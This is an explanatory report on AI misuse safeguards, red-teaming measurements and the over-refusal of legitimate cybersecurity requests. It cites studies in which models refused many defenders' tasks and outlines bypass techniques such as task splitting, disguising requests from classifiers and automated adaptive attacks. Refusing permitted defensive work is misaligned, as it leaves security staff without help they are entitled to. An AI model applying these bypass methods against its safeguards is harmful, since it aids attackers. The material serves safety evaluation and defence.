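An average over all sessions also hides who bears the cost. Someone who uses Fable to edit marketing copy may never meet a cyber block, while a security engineer may meet several before lunch. Сизов (2026), in *Дослідники з кібербезпеки незадоволені обмеженнями у Fable від Anthropic*, relays complaints that security researchers made in the week of Fable 5's launch. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's X-Force security team said the model rejected anything even indirectly related to cybersecurity, including reading a blog post. Matt Suiche,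 another veteran of the field, said that a request for secure code was enough to get a user downgraded. Anthropic's own July categories list secure coding as benign, so by its own standard those blocks were mistakes. (A classifier that Anthropic added later in June made false positives in routine coding more common.)

### What happened to defenders' requests

Complaints on social media are a skewed sample because they come from dissatisfied users. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) used a fairer sample of 2,390 requests from a US student competition in which teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request had a legitimate defensive purpose. The study covered three models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3.

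The models refused 12.2 percent of the requests overall, ranging from 6.6 percent for Llama to 19.5 percent for Claude. The type of task mattered more than the model:

| Defensive task | Refused |
|---|---|
| Hardening a system against attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

The models also refused requests more often when they contained words such as "exploit" or "payload" (30.5 percent, compared with 11.2 percent of the rest). But when Campbell and colleagues tried to predict refusals, checking for such words worked little better than guessing, while a numerical summary of each request's overall meaning worked well. The models were apparently responding to how closely a request resembled an attack, and defenders' requests often do because their work involves describing attacks. Suiche,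 by contrast, thought Fable's safeguards seemed to rely on a crude list of forbidden words.

Telling the model about the competition, or about being on the defending team, made refusals more likely. The models refused 21.8 percent of requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6 percent of those that did not. The difference could reflect harder tasks, since people may explain themselves more when they ask for something sensitive. But when the researchers rewrote the refused requests without the claim of authorisation, the refusal rate for that group of tasks fell to 13.7 percent. Attackers often pretend to be authorised, so the models may have learned to treat the claim as a warning sign.

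The study is a limited guide to current products. Its models are old, and it measured their trained refusals, with no separate cyber classifiers like Fable's. It also counted vague, generic answers as refusals, which raises the totals. Models still have trouble with claims of authorisation, but they now seem to err by trusting them too readily as well. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims it cannot verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. Without outside proof, a model has no good way to decide whether to believe such a claim, so it risks either refusing honest testers or helping people who lie about being authorised.

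One response is to give the claim less weight. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging the technical content of a request on five points: its contribution to an attack, the harm that could follow, its technical complexity, its value to defenders, and how often legitimate users ask for it. The last point addresses the base-rate problem in the threshold example. If a thousand honest engineers make a request for every attacker who does, blocking it obstructs mostly legitimate work, even when the answer would help the attacker. The proposal would make refusals more consistent and harder to overcome by persuasion. It can't distinguish an honest tester from a criminal who needs the same exploit, so a developer would still need vetted access for the riskiest work.

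### Where each layer gives way

Refusal training is the weakest layer. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) cites two explanations from earlier research for why it fails. First, developers train a model both to follow instructions and to decline dangerous ones, and an unusual prompt can make these aims conflict. Second, a model may be capable with kinds of text that its safety training hardly covered. Anthropic treats these failures as normal. When Pliny the Liberator claimed to have broken Fable 5, the company told SecurityWeek that almost all language models can be coaxed into answering requests they would otherwise refuse, and that the separate classifiers keep running when this happens.

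Those classifiers can misclassify a disguised request. Cunningham and colleagues found two weaknesses in Anthropic's earlier system, which checked the question and the answer separately. Attackers could scatter a harmful question through a longer, innocent-looking text, or have the model phrase its answer so that it made sense only alongside the question. The replacement classifier checks both together, which makes these disguises much less effective. Some can still work, because a classifier is usually smaller than the model it guards and may fail to interpret text that the model can.

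Some harmful requests need no disguise. The programmer's question about the crashing server is an ordinary debugging request even if the person asking plans to crash somebody else's server. In biology, Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like normal research. It cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. A state laboratory can produce a plausible research plan because its staff are real researchers. Improving how the classifier interprets such requests won't help, because it already interprets them correctly.

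An attacker can also split a task into parts that are each permitted, as Trajectory Labs did with Fable 5.1. A classifier run on the whole conversation can catch some of these attempts, but not if the attacker spreads the parts over several conversations or accounts. A company can link those requests by monitoring its own records, but it cannot see parts sent to a competitor or to a model on the attacker's own computer.

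To split a harmful task into innocent requests, an attacker has to know how to divide it and reassemble the results. Someone who can break exploit development into a dozen innocent programming questions already understands a good deal about exploit development. The tactic therefore probably does more to speed up experts than to make up for a beginner's lack of expertise. That could change if another AI model does the dividing.

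Access controls fail when an attacker poses as a legitimate customer or takes over a vetted account, because the safeguards are designed to give looser treatment to users who appear entitled to it. Measures based on a user's record, such as OpenAI's stricter setting for flagged users, apply only while the company knows who the user is, and a flagged user can try to return under another name.

An attacker who runs an open-weight model with its refusals removed avoids all these layers, including the developer's account records and later review. Campbell and colleagues point out that this is unfair to defenders, because attackers can choose a model that never refuses, while defenders inside a company generally have to use the products their employer approves.

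### When layers multiply protection

Stacked safeguards block more harmful requests when their misses are unrelated than when they overlap. Suppose three layers miss 10, 20 and 30 percent of harmful requests. If the misses are independent, 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.006, or 0.6 percent, of harmful requests get past all three. If the other two layers also miss every request that the best layer misses, 10 percent get through, the same as with the best layer alone.

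The combined miss rate is the product of each layer's miss rate on the requests that got past the earlier layers. Those requests are unusually hard to catch. If the first layer misses 10 percent of harmful requests, the second misses half of those, and the third misses 60 percent of the rest, 3 percent get through, five times the rate expected if the layers failed independently. Testing each safeguard separately on ordinary harmful requests would not reveal this higher rate.

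Layers are more likely to fail separately if they rely on different information. Cunningham and colleagues found some direct evidence of this in about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to bypass safeguards on weapons questions. The scores from the internal probe and an outside classifier agreed less closely than those from two outside classifiers. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than two classifiers did together. This is probably because the probe uses the guarded model's internal representation of a request, so it may detect a disguised request that an outside classifier misses. The researchers chose the weighting between the probe and the classifier on the same data they used to test the combination, which may exaggerate the gain a little.

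When a lightweight first check decides which requests reach a more compute-intensive second one, a harmful request gets through if either check misses it. Suppose the first misses 2 percent of harmful requests and the second misses 5 percent of those it receives. About 6.9 percent then get through. If both checks ran on every request, either could block, and their misses were independent, only 0.1 percent would get through. This is why Anthropic sets its first stage to flag generously. The two-stage design saves compute, but it does not provide two independent layers of protection.

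### Minor, narrow harmful and universal bypasses

When something does get through, its importance depends first on how much it opens up. Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of bypass:

- A minor bypass unlocks only requests inside the safety margin. An example would be getting Fable 5 to carry out a routine code review that its classifier had blocked as a precaution.
- A narrow harmful bypass unlocks a specific harmful behaviour and little else, such as writing an exploit for one type of flaw.
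- A universal bypass is a single technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviours, so that the attacker can take it from one stage of an attack to the next.

At the end of June 2026, Anthropic considered all the bypasses reported for Fable 5 to be minor. It generally rates narrow harmful bypasses as low to moderate in severity, because an attacker who can get help with only one step must find another way to do the rest. This is reasonable for a long operation, but less reassuring when that one step is the hard one. For example, in the weeks before React2Shell became public, the hard step in attacking websites built with React would have been finding the vulnerability.

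Cunningham and colleagues call a bypass technique "universal" if it works consistently on most of the test questions in one domain, so a universal bypass for biology may not work for cybersecurity. Their testers tried to get detailed answers to eight weapons-related questions. To meet the strictest standard, a technique had to get answers to all eight with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Because there were only eight questions, a technique could meet that standard and still fail on many others. A technique that got answers to seven would not meet it but would still be a serious problem. A report that a system has no known universal bypass is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which domain the testers covered and what standard they used.

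### How much a bypass degrades the answer

A bypass can get past a safeguard and still produce a bad answer. The model may have to decode a disguised question, stay in a role or follow pages of odd instructions while solving the problem. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality the "jailbreak tax."

*The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measured how much less useful a model's answers become when an attack bypasses its safeguards. The researchers trained models to refuse harmless questions with checkable answers, including school mathematics problems, then used known attacks to get past the refusals and marked the answers. Some attacks made the model up to 91 percent less useful. Others caused no loss, so bypassing safeguards does not always make a model less useful. The study found no clear link between how often an attack got an answer and how good the answer was. Attacks that succeeded more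 than 99 percent of the time could still reduce accuracy by up to 26 percent. A success rate alone may therefore greatly overstate what an attacker gains.

Cunningham and colleagues saw similar losses with two methods of disguising requests. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2 percent on a set of difficult four-option science questions, but it scored 49 percent with one method and 32.3 percent with the other. The second score is not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing.

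Newer models lose much less performance when a bypass is used. Zhu and colleagues, all at Anthropic, tested 28 bypasses on five sets of mostly biological questions. To imitate a skilled attacker, they tried ten ways of asking for each bypass and kept the best result. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1 percent of its normal score on average. Opus 4.6 lost 7.7 percent with no limit on its thinking, and it still beat Sonnet 4.5 without a bypass on all five sets. Most of the 28 bypasses relied on some form of encoding, which the stronger models were better at decoding.

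The loss in performance also depended on the bypass, and techniques that added more text to the request tended to produce worse answers. The best technique, an automated attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, searches for text that misleads the classifier and leaves the question unchanged. It got 92 to 100 percent of 25 harmful biology requests past Anthropic's classifier, depending on the model, and lowered Opus 4.6's score by about 2 percent. Versions that were more effective against the classifier did not produce worse answers. Developers therefore can't assume that stronger classifiers will force attackers to accept weaker performance, and Zhu and colleagues recommend that safety arguments for the most capable models not depend on this loss.

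That advice is sound for questions of knowledge, where the evidence is best. Cyberattacks are different because they involve long chains of reasoning and action. Across the models, the average performance loss was 21.8 percent on a question set that needed a lot of reasoning, compared with 12 percent on one that mainly tested recall. In a preliminary test on a task that required acting autonomously over many steps, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost about 40 percent of its performance when some of the bypasses were used.

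Small errors may explain part of this, because they accumulate. Suppose a model gets each step right 95 percent of the time. It will complete 20 steps without an error in 36 percent of attempts. If a bypass lowers the figure for each step to 90 percent, only 12 percent of attempts will succeed. A model that can test its work and correct mistakes will do better, and the newest models are good at both. Nobody has yet published a full set of measurements for cyber tasks on models as strong as Fable 5.1 or Astra, so how much a bypass reduces performance is least certain for cyber tasks, where it could matter most.

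## Measuring how much effort a bypass takes

The UK AI Security Institute has found a universal bypass for every system it has tested, so safeguards differ mainly in how much work it takes to get past them. A safeguard stops only people who don't look for a bypass if anyone can find a working one on a public forum in ten minutes. When specialists need weeks to find one, most criminals will never manage it, and the developer has more chances to notice those who try.

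Testers measure this effort in four main ways:

| Measure | What testers count | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Share of attempts that produce a harmful answer | The skill and time behind each attempt |
| Expert hours | Working time until a specialist has a universal bypass | Earlier practice, and any inside information the specialist had |
| Money | Charges for running the models until a search finds a bypass | Labour, building the attack tools, and replacing banned accounts |
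| Bounty and contest results | How many outsiders succeed, and how often | People who never entered, or who kept what they found |

### What the numbers depend on

Success rates are easy to misread because they can be calculated per attempt or per request. Suppose an attacker tries each of 10 harmful requests 100 times and gets exactly one harmful answer for each of 8 requests. The success rate is 0.8 percent per attempt but 80 percent per request, and a tester could honestly publish either figure.

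The success rate of an attack also depends on the length of the conversation. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) compared single-message attacks with attacks spread over several messages, and found that their success rates on the same model differed by up to 55 percentage points. The longer attacks succeeded more often on some models and less often on others.

Evaluators also have to decide which answers are harmful. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) used five AI judges from different companies to rate 6,840 apparent successes. One judge rated 66.5 percent of them harmful and another only 20 percent, so if the study had used a single judge, its result could have more than tripled depending on which one it used.

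The number of hours an expert needs to find a bypass is closer to what a developer wants to know, but it depends heavily on the expert. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) notes that many of its outside testers build up knowledge and attack techniques over successive launches. A bypass that takes one of these testers six hours may draw on years of earlier work, and the same tester might need far longer on an unfamiliar company's model.

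Contests bring in more people and more ideas. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that the testing firm has paid more than $1 million in prizes for attacks on AI models. One set of results covers 4,508 testers, who sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and succeeded 157,308 times. Only 1,179 of the testers, about a quarter, succeeded at all, and they averaged 133 successes each. The overall success rate of 2.8 percent per message is therefore a poor guide to how either a typical tester or a good one performs. An unclaimed prize may mean that the safeguard is strong or that the prize is too small to interest the people who could win it.

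### The 40-fold rise in expert effort

The UK AI Security Institute measured how long it took experts to bypass the safeguards on two leading models released six months apart in 2024–25. On the first, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness. Bypassing the second took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required developing a new universal bypass. The two bypasses worked about equally well.

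This is good evidence that safeguards can improve quickly, but its scope is narrow. The test covered only requests for help with biological misuse, one of the areas that developers defend most heavily. It also compared just two models, and the ratio depends a lot on how quickly the expert bypassed the first one's safeguards. If the expert had needed half an hour to find the publicly known weakness, the increase would have been 14-fold. Seven hours is still less than a working day, although the institute expects that a novice would take far longer.

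Other models and other kinds of request showed much less progress. Basic, widely available techniques still bypassed the safeguards of some recent models, while specialists needed many hours to bypass those of others released at about the same time. Bypasses for requests outside biology were often easier to find, partly because a developer may build an extra monitor that covers only one category. Coverage had gaps even within a category, and models answered some malicious requests without any bypass.

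OpenAI reports a similar difference in its monitoring for GPT-5.6. On deliberately difficult test cases, the system caught 94.8 percent of the biological ones and 80.6 percent of the cyber ones. The two sets may not be equally hard, so the gap is only suggestive.

The institute found almost no sign that more capable models are harder to fool. In data from a public attack contest, differences in general ability accounted for less than 10 percent of the variation in how well models resisted. A more capable model can be easier to attack, for example when it understands a language that the weaker model monitoring it does not. Xander Davies of the institute, speaking in *State of Jailbreaks*, attributes the progress so far to effort and investment by developers. If so, a developer that spends little on safeguards cannot expect its next model to resist attacks better just because it is more capable.

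### What FAR.AI's leaderboard measured

Comparing developers properly requires running the same attacks on every model. In July 2026, the non-profit research organisation FAR.AI published such a comparison, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The team collected 67 building blocks for bypasses, mostly from published research, code repositories and online forums, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 that one experienced red-teamer had put together.

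The targets were 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half asked for technical information that is dangerous whatever the stated purpose, and the other half made their harmful aim obvious. Trying every combination on every request would have taken more than two million conversations for four models, so the team searched in three stages:

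1. It tried each combination on 8 requests per area and kept those that worked on at least 4.
2. It tried the survivors on 24 new requests and again kept those that worked on at least half.
3. It ran the rest on all 72 requests in the area and called a combination universal if it worked on at least 75 percent.

The early stages probably discarded few good candidates, because a combination that works on 75 percent of requests has only about a 3 percent chance of failing the first stage.

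| Model | Universal bypasses among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above an estimated $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above an estimated $14,000 |

Expertise made a large difference on the two weaker models. About 6 percent of the random combinations worked on Grok, compared with 77 percent of the expert's. For Gemini, the figures were about 2 and 46 percent. The expert mostly exploited the same weak areas that the random search had exposed, but more reliably.

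Even the weaker models did better in biology. The random search found no universal bypass there for either of them, and for Grok 4.5 none of the expert's combinations worked as one either. In its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI says $58 is enough to get harmful information from Grok in every area tested, which is a stronger claim than the paper's results support. Grok's previous version, 4.3, had 10 universal bypasses in biology. SpaceXAI, its developer, seems to have fixed that weakness while leaving the other four areas about as exposed as before, or more so.

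The dollar figures need some care, because the study contains three different prices for a universal cyber bypass of Grok 4.5:

- $24 is the total spent on the search in that area divided by the number of bypasses found, which is the kind of average behind FAR.AI's headline figures.
- $206 is the estimated cost for an attacker who wants only one. This attacker screens each combination on a few requests, confirms the promising ones on about a hundred, and stops at the first success.
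- $954 is the estimate for an attacker who skips the screening.

The middle figure is the most realistic, since an attacker has no use for dozens of bypasses that do the same thing. By that measure, bypassing Gemini's safeguards cost between $307 and $581 in the four areas where they broke. The top of that range is almost twice the "under $300" in the announcement. All these prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, and they exclude wages. Timm and colleagues recommend using the prices to compare models, and the models' ranking stayed the same when the team varied its assumptions.

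The counts are probably too low. People checked a sample of the answers and found that the automated graders had missed 23.6 percent of the real successes and counted 2.3 percent of the failures as successes. But the graders did not check whether an answer was scientifically correct, so some of the successes may have been useless to an attacker.

### What a thousand failures can show

For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the search produced only failures. Statistics can put a limit on what that means. Suppose each attempt has the same chance *p* of succeeding, independently of the others. The chance that 1,000 attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting this to 5 percent and solving gives

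*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003, or 0.3 percent.

If 1,000 bypass attempts all fail, the 95 percent upper bound on the true success rate is 0.3 percent. At any higher rate, 1,000 straight failures would happen less than one time in twenty. The "rule of three" approximates this bound by dividing 3 by the number of failed attempts.

At a success rate of 0.3 percent, somebody who made another 1,000 attempts would have a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. So a test in which all 1,000 attempts fail can't rule out a bypass that a second test of the same size would very likely find.

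FAR.AI's $14,000 figure comes from the same reasoning. If at most 3 combinations in 1,000 work, an attacker choosing at random has to try at least 333 on average, and the team estimated the cost of those attempts. Some attackers would be lucky and pay much less. The paper gives the same figure, $14,200, for Grok and Gemini in biology, where the random search also failed. Because the figure reflects how far the team searched, it can't be used to rank the models the search failed to break.

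The calculation also requires the attempts to be independent, which they rarely are. A tester may learn little more from a thousand slight variations on one idea than from trying it once. If those thousand attempts were equivalent to only 100 independent ones, the upper bound would rise to about 3 percent.

A more serious problem is that real attackers learn from their failures. If exactly one of 100,000 possible phrasings gets past a safeguard, someone guessing at random would probably fail 1,000 times in a row. But if each response revealed which half of the remaining phrasings contained the right one, the attacker would find it in 17 attempts, because halving 100,000 seventeen times leaves less than one. Real safeguards reveal much less, but a bound calculated from random guesses still doesn't apply to someone who adapts.

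Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses because running them across all combinations and requests would have been too expensive. Such attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models.

### GPT-5.6 Sol, unbroken and broken

Tests of GPT-5.6 Sol show how much this omission can matter. FAR.AI tested the model in the week of 13 July 2026 and found no bypasses. OpenAI's system card, published a few days earlier, describes several rounds of testing by the UK AI Security Institute, which found universal cyber bypasses in every round, often within hours. Some worked on long tasks in which the model acted by itself, including finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. They also seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact.

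The two results are compatible. The institute's experts could change their approach after each failure, and they had information that ordinary attackers lack. They could read the policy's exact wording and the reasoning of the model that monitored conversations, and they saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. An outsider without this information would probably have needed longer.

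Timing may also explain some of the difference. OpenAI worked to fix the reported bypasses before launch, so FAR.AI attacked a stronger product than the institute had. But the institute expected further testing to find similar bypasses, which suggests the fixes addressed particular techniques but not the underlying weakness.

At an assumed $200 an hour, ten hours of an expert's time would cost $2,000, far below FAR.AI's estimate of $14,000. That estimate is for one method of searching, and an attacker could use another.

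The results were similar for the previous model, GPT-5.5. The institute took six hours to develop a universal bypass that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. FAR.AI later found no universal bypass for GPT-5.5 either.

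OpenAI had searched for bypasses of GPT-5.6 itself, using more than 700,000 GPU hours (hours of work by specialised AI chips). At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that would be $1.4 million. The company tested its best find on a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks:

| Condition | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No bypass, blocking switched off | 83.6% |
| Bypass, blocking switched off | 83.0% |
| Bypass, safeguards as they were during early testing | 10.0% |
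| Bypass, after further fixes | 0% |

The first two rows show that the bypass barely affected the model's skill. The last row shows that OpenAI can stop a bypass once it knows about it. That is little evidence that it can stop new ones, which the institute's experts kept finding within hours despite all that computing.

Passing a test of known techniques shows only that a model meets a minimum standard. Developers can read the same forums and papers as the testers and train their safeguards on the techniques they find there. A model that passes has defences against known attacks, but a serious attacker will modify those attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* makes the same point, calling the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health."

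Failing the test is much more informative than passing it. Testers bypassed the safeguards on Grok and Gemini with techniques that took little effort and that competing developers already knew how to block. Those safeguards were weak, regardless of the testers' skill or inside information.

### Automated attackers against Anthropic's models

Adaptive attacks no longer require an expert. Franco, of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used open-weight AI models to attack three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests on subjects from fraud to malware. Some attacks disguised the request in a fixed way, some rephrased it once to make it more persuasive, and others revised it repeatedly in response to the target's answers. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of the five AI judges rated the answer harmful.

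Fixed disguises succeeded in 0.17 percent of about 47,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04 percent of a similar number on Fable 5. Adaptive search succeeded on 8.5 percent of requests to Opus 4.8 and 5.0 percent of requests to Fable 5, so a test limited to fixed disguises would have made both models look almost impossible to bypass.

Against each Fable model, more than half of adaptive search's apparent successes came at the first of three steps. The attacking model seldom had to search for long, and more compute would have helped it little.

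Franco ran only persuasion and adaptive search in full on all three models, which allows a direct comparison:

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, all subjects | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Success rate, cybersecurity | 9.24% | 0.28% | 1.17% |
| Attempts that got any answer | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Success rate among answered attempts, adaptive search | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
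| Success rate among answered attempts, persuasion | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, had the worst overall result, mostly because of subjects outside the main concern of misuse safeguards, such as psychological manipulation and white-collar crime. In cybersecurity, both Fable models did far better than Opus 4.8. The apparent fourfold rise from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 was from 4 successes to 17, in about 1,450 attempts on each.

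The lower rows help to explain the differences. Fable 5 often gave no answer at all, and when it did answer, adaptive search broke it about as often as it broke Opus 4.8. Giving no answer still works as a safeguard, since it gives an attacker no help, but it may also hurt honest users, whom this study did not include. Persuasion, however, worked much more often on Fable 5.1, even among the attempts that each model answered.

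These figures have several limitations. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two, which may have made Fable 5.1 look weaker than it is. The ranking of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 also depends on the voting threshold. If two of the judges' five votes had been enough to count as a success, Opus 4.8 would have come out slightly worse. The study did not model all the filters and monitoring around a finished product, and these would lower the success rates. Finally, the judges rated harm and did not apply Anthropic's policy. One success against Opus 4.8 was a response to a general request about exploiting a common type of memory flaw that named no particular target program. Security textbooks cover that subject, so the answer may have been of very little use to an attacker.

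### Results for current models

The latest models can still be bypassed, though not often on a single try. In November 2026, Gray Swan tested three of them with attacks that sought help with chemical and biological weapons. Attacks on GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 1.4 percent of chemical attempts and 2.9 percent of biological ones. The rates were 2.3 and 3.3 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol, and 5.7 and 6.2 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. A chemical attack therefore succeeded about once in 71 attempts on Astra and once in 18 on Gemini.

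Gray Swan collects attacks from its public contests and keeps its test questions private, so developers can't train their models on them. This makes its results harder to game than those of a test built from published prompts. However, the results don't cover cyber misuse, and a rate per attempt doesn't show whether any single technique was universal.

The firm's contest of 16–27 November covered 24 models and produced an even wider range. Testers broke GPT-6.1 Terra in 0.3 percent of attempts and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in 11.4 percent, a 38-fold difference. As in the earlier studies, the choice of model matters a great deal to an attacker. Someone who fails against the best-defended model can try another, provided it is good enough for the task.

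On 1 December, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched a safety index that includes offensive cyber requests. The company's *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the score combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers similar harmless ones. The index gives more weight to refusals. Including harmless requests is useful because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the other measures in this section.

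Its main limitation for dual-use work is its choice of requests. Artificial Analysis began with harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, so the first version avoids most of the hard cases, such as a request for an exploit that could come from either a criminal or a tester. It also uses common attack techniques, with more sophisticated ones to follow in later versions. A good score therefore sets another floor. Comparisons between open-weight and commercial models also need care, because Artificial Analysis runs open-weight models without safety classifiers, as an attacker could, but tests commercial models through their developers' own services.

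### Spreading the cost over many tasks

All these methods measure the effort of finding a bypass, but an attacker also cares about how often it can be used. If a universal bypass costs $14,000 to find and works for 1,000 tasks, it costs $14 per task. That would add about 8 percent to the $168 it typically cost to take over the UK institute's simulated company network with GPT-6.2 Astra. Criminals could lower the cost per task further by sharing or selling the bypass.

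A bypass that works only once is far less economical, especially for cyberattacks. OpenAI estimates that serious help with an attack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If each of 100 exchanges needed its own $100 bypass, a single attack would cost $10,000, almost as much as the universal bypass that worked on all 1,000 tasks. OpenAI therefore concentrates on universal bypasses and worries less about those that work on only one task.

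The cost per task also depends on how long the bypass keeps working. If the developer notices the $14,000 bypass and blocks it after 20 tasks, the attacker has paid $700 per task. Faster monitoring can therefore make each task 50 times as expensive without making the bypass any harder to find.

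## Measuring what a bypass adds to tools already available

Even a cheap bypass is worth little to an attacker unless it works better than the tools they already have. Capability gain measures the difference. For a given attacker, task, budget and deadline:

capability gain = chance of success with the bypassed model − chance of success with the best available alternative

The alternatives to a bypassed model are whatever else the attacker could realistically use, including search engines, fuzzers, public exploit toolkits and other AI models. If one of them works better than the bypassed model, the gain from the bypass is zero.

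In an invented example, someone trying to break into a company's server has a 10 percent chance of success unaided, 25 percent with a weaker AI model that anyone can use, and 27 percent with the bypassed model. The gain is 17 percentage points compared with no AI, but only 2 compared with the weaker model. Most of the 17 points come from help that was available anyway, so a developer deciding how urgently to fix this bypass needs the smaller figure. Two points can still matter, because if 1,000 such people try, 20 more would be expected to succeed than with the weaker model.

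The best alternative to a bypass depends on the attacker. A government hacking team that succeeds 80 percent of the time with its own tools may gain almost nothing from a bypass that greatly expands what a beginner can do. A figure for capability gain therefore means little without a description of the attacker.

Attackers can also combine tools. If the person in the example tries both models and the two fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.73 × 0.75), or about 45 percent. That is 20 points higher than for one attempt with the public model, but most of the gain comes from having a second try, since two independent attempts with the public model alone would succeed about 44 percent of the time. In practice, a model often fails twice in the same way, and a different model may then help more than another attempt. The gain from adding the bypassed model would therefore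 be somewhere between 1.5 and 20 points, and a test would be needed to narrow that range.

### Designing a fair comparison

A comparison test gives the same tasks to the bypassed model and to the alternatives. Several mistakes can distort the result:

| Mistake | Effect on the measured gain |
|---|---|
| The alternative gets a smaller budget or less expert help | Too large |
| Testers leave on safeguards that an attacker could easily remove from the alternative | Too large |
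| Testers switch off the main model's safeguards and never try the bypass itself | Too large, if the bypass makes answers worse |
| Nearly every model solves the tasks, or nearly none does | Too small |
| A model cheats and nobody notices | Wrong in either direction |

A model's token budget, the amount of text it can process during a task, can greatly affect its measured ability. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* describes a study by Lyptus Research that rated models by how long their hacking tasks would take a human. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks of about 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens (small pieces of text) and 10.5 hours with ten million. A tester who gave two models different budgets could mistake the effect of the budget for a difference in skill.

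The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) avoided this in July 2026, when it compared open-weight models with commercial ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes 70 short tasks, on which each model got five attempts of up to 2.5 million tokens. AISI also ran each model about ten times, with up to 100 million tokens per run, on a simulated company network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to break through.

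The same number of tokens costs different amounts on different models. A full run on the network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with $46 and $1.19 with the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, respectively. An attacker could therefore buy 71 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run. If each DeepSeek run had an independent 1 percent chance of success, at least one of the 71 would succeed about half the time, but if the task were beyond the model, all 71 would fail. A good test therefore includes results for equal tokens and for equal money.

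Expert help is harder to equalise. AISI did not make a special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models and notes that this probably understates their capabilities slightly, which would make any gain over them look too large. The problem is likely to be worse when a developer compares its own model, which its staff know well, with a competitor's. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) suggests that results with such models may depend heavily on how well people direct them and check their work.

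Detecting small gains also takes many runs. To have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing success rates of 25 and 27 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level, a tester would need about 7,500 runs of each model. At AISI's prices for Opus and GLM-5.2, those runs would cost almost $1 million. Distinguishing 10 percent from 27 percent would take only about 80 runs of each.

In September 2026, Anthropic published a comparison that shows the difficulty. It tested Mythos Preview against GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in August. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the results on ExploitBench, a set of known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Mythos Preview's success rate was therefore 1.5 percentage points higher, with a 95 percent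 confidence interval from about −3 to +6. That interval is too narrow, because it treats the attempts as independent when they were repeated on only 41 flaws. The test shows that the two models were close at this task, but it can't rule out an advantage of several points for Mythos Preview.

The tasks have to be hard enough to show differences between the models. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, higher than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but scored lower than both on ExploitBench. Epoch AI suspects that the best models have already reached CyberGym's practical ceiling, partly because some of its task descriptions are too vague. Someone who used only CyberGym might conclude that a bypass of Fable 5 offered nothing beyond what a free model already does, but the ExploitBench results suggest otherwise.

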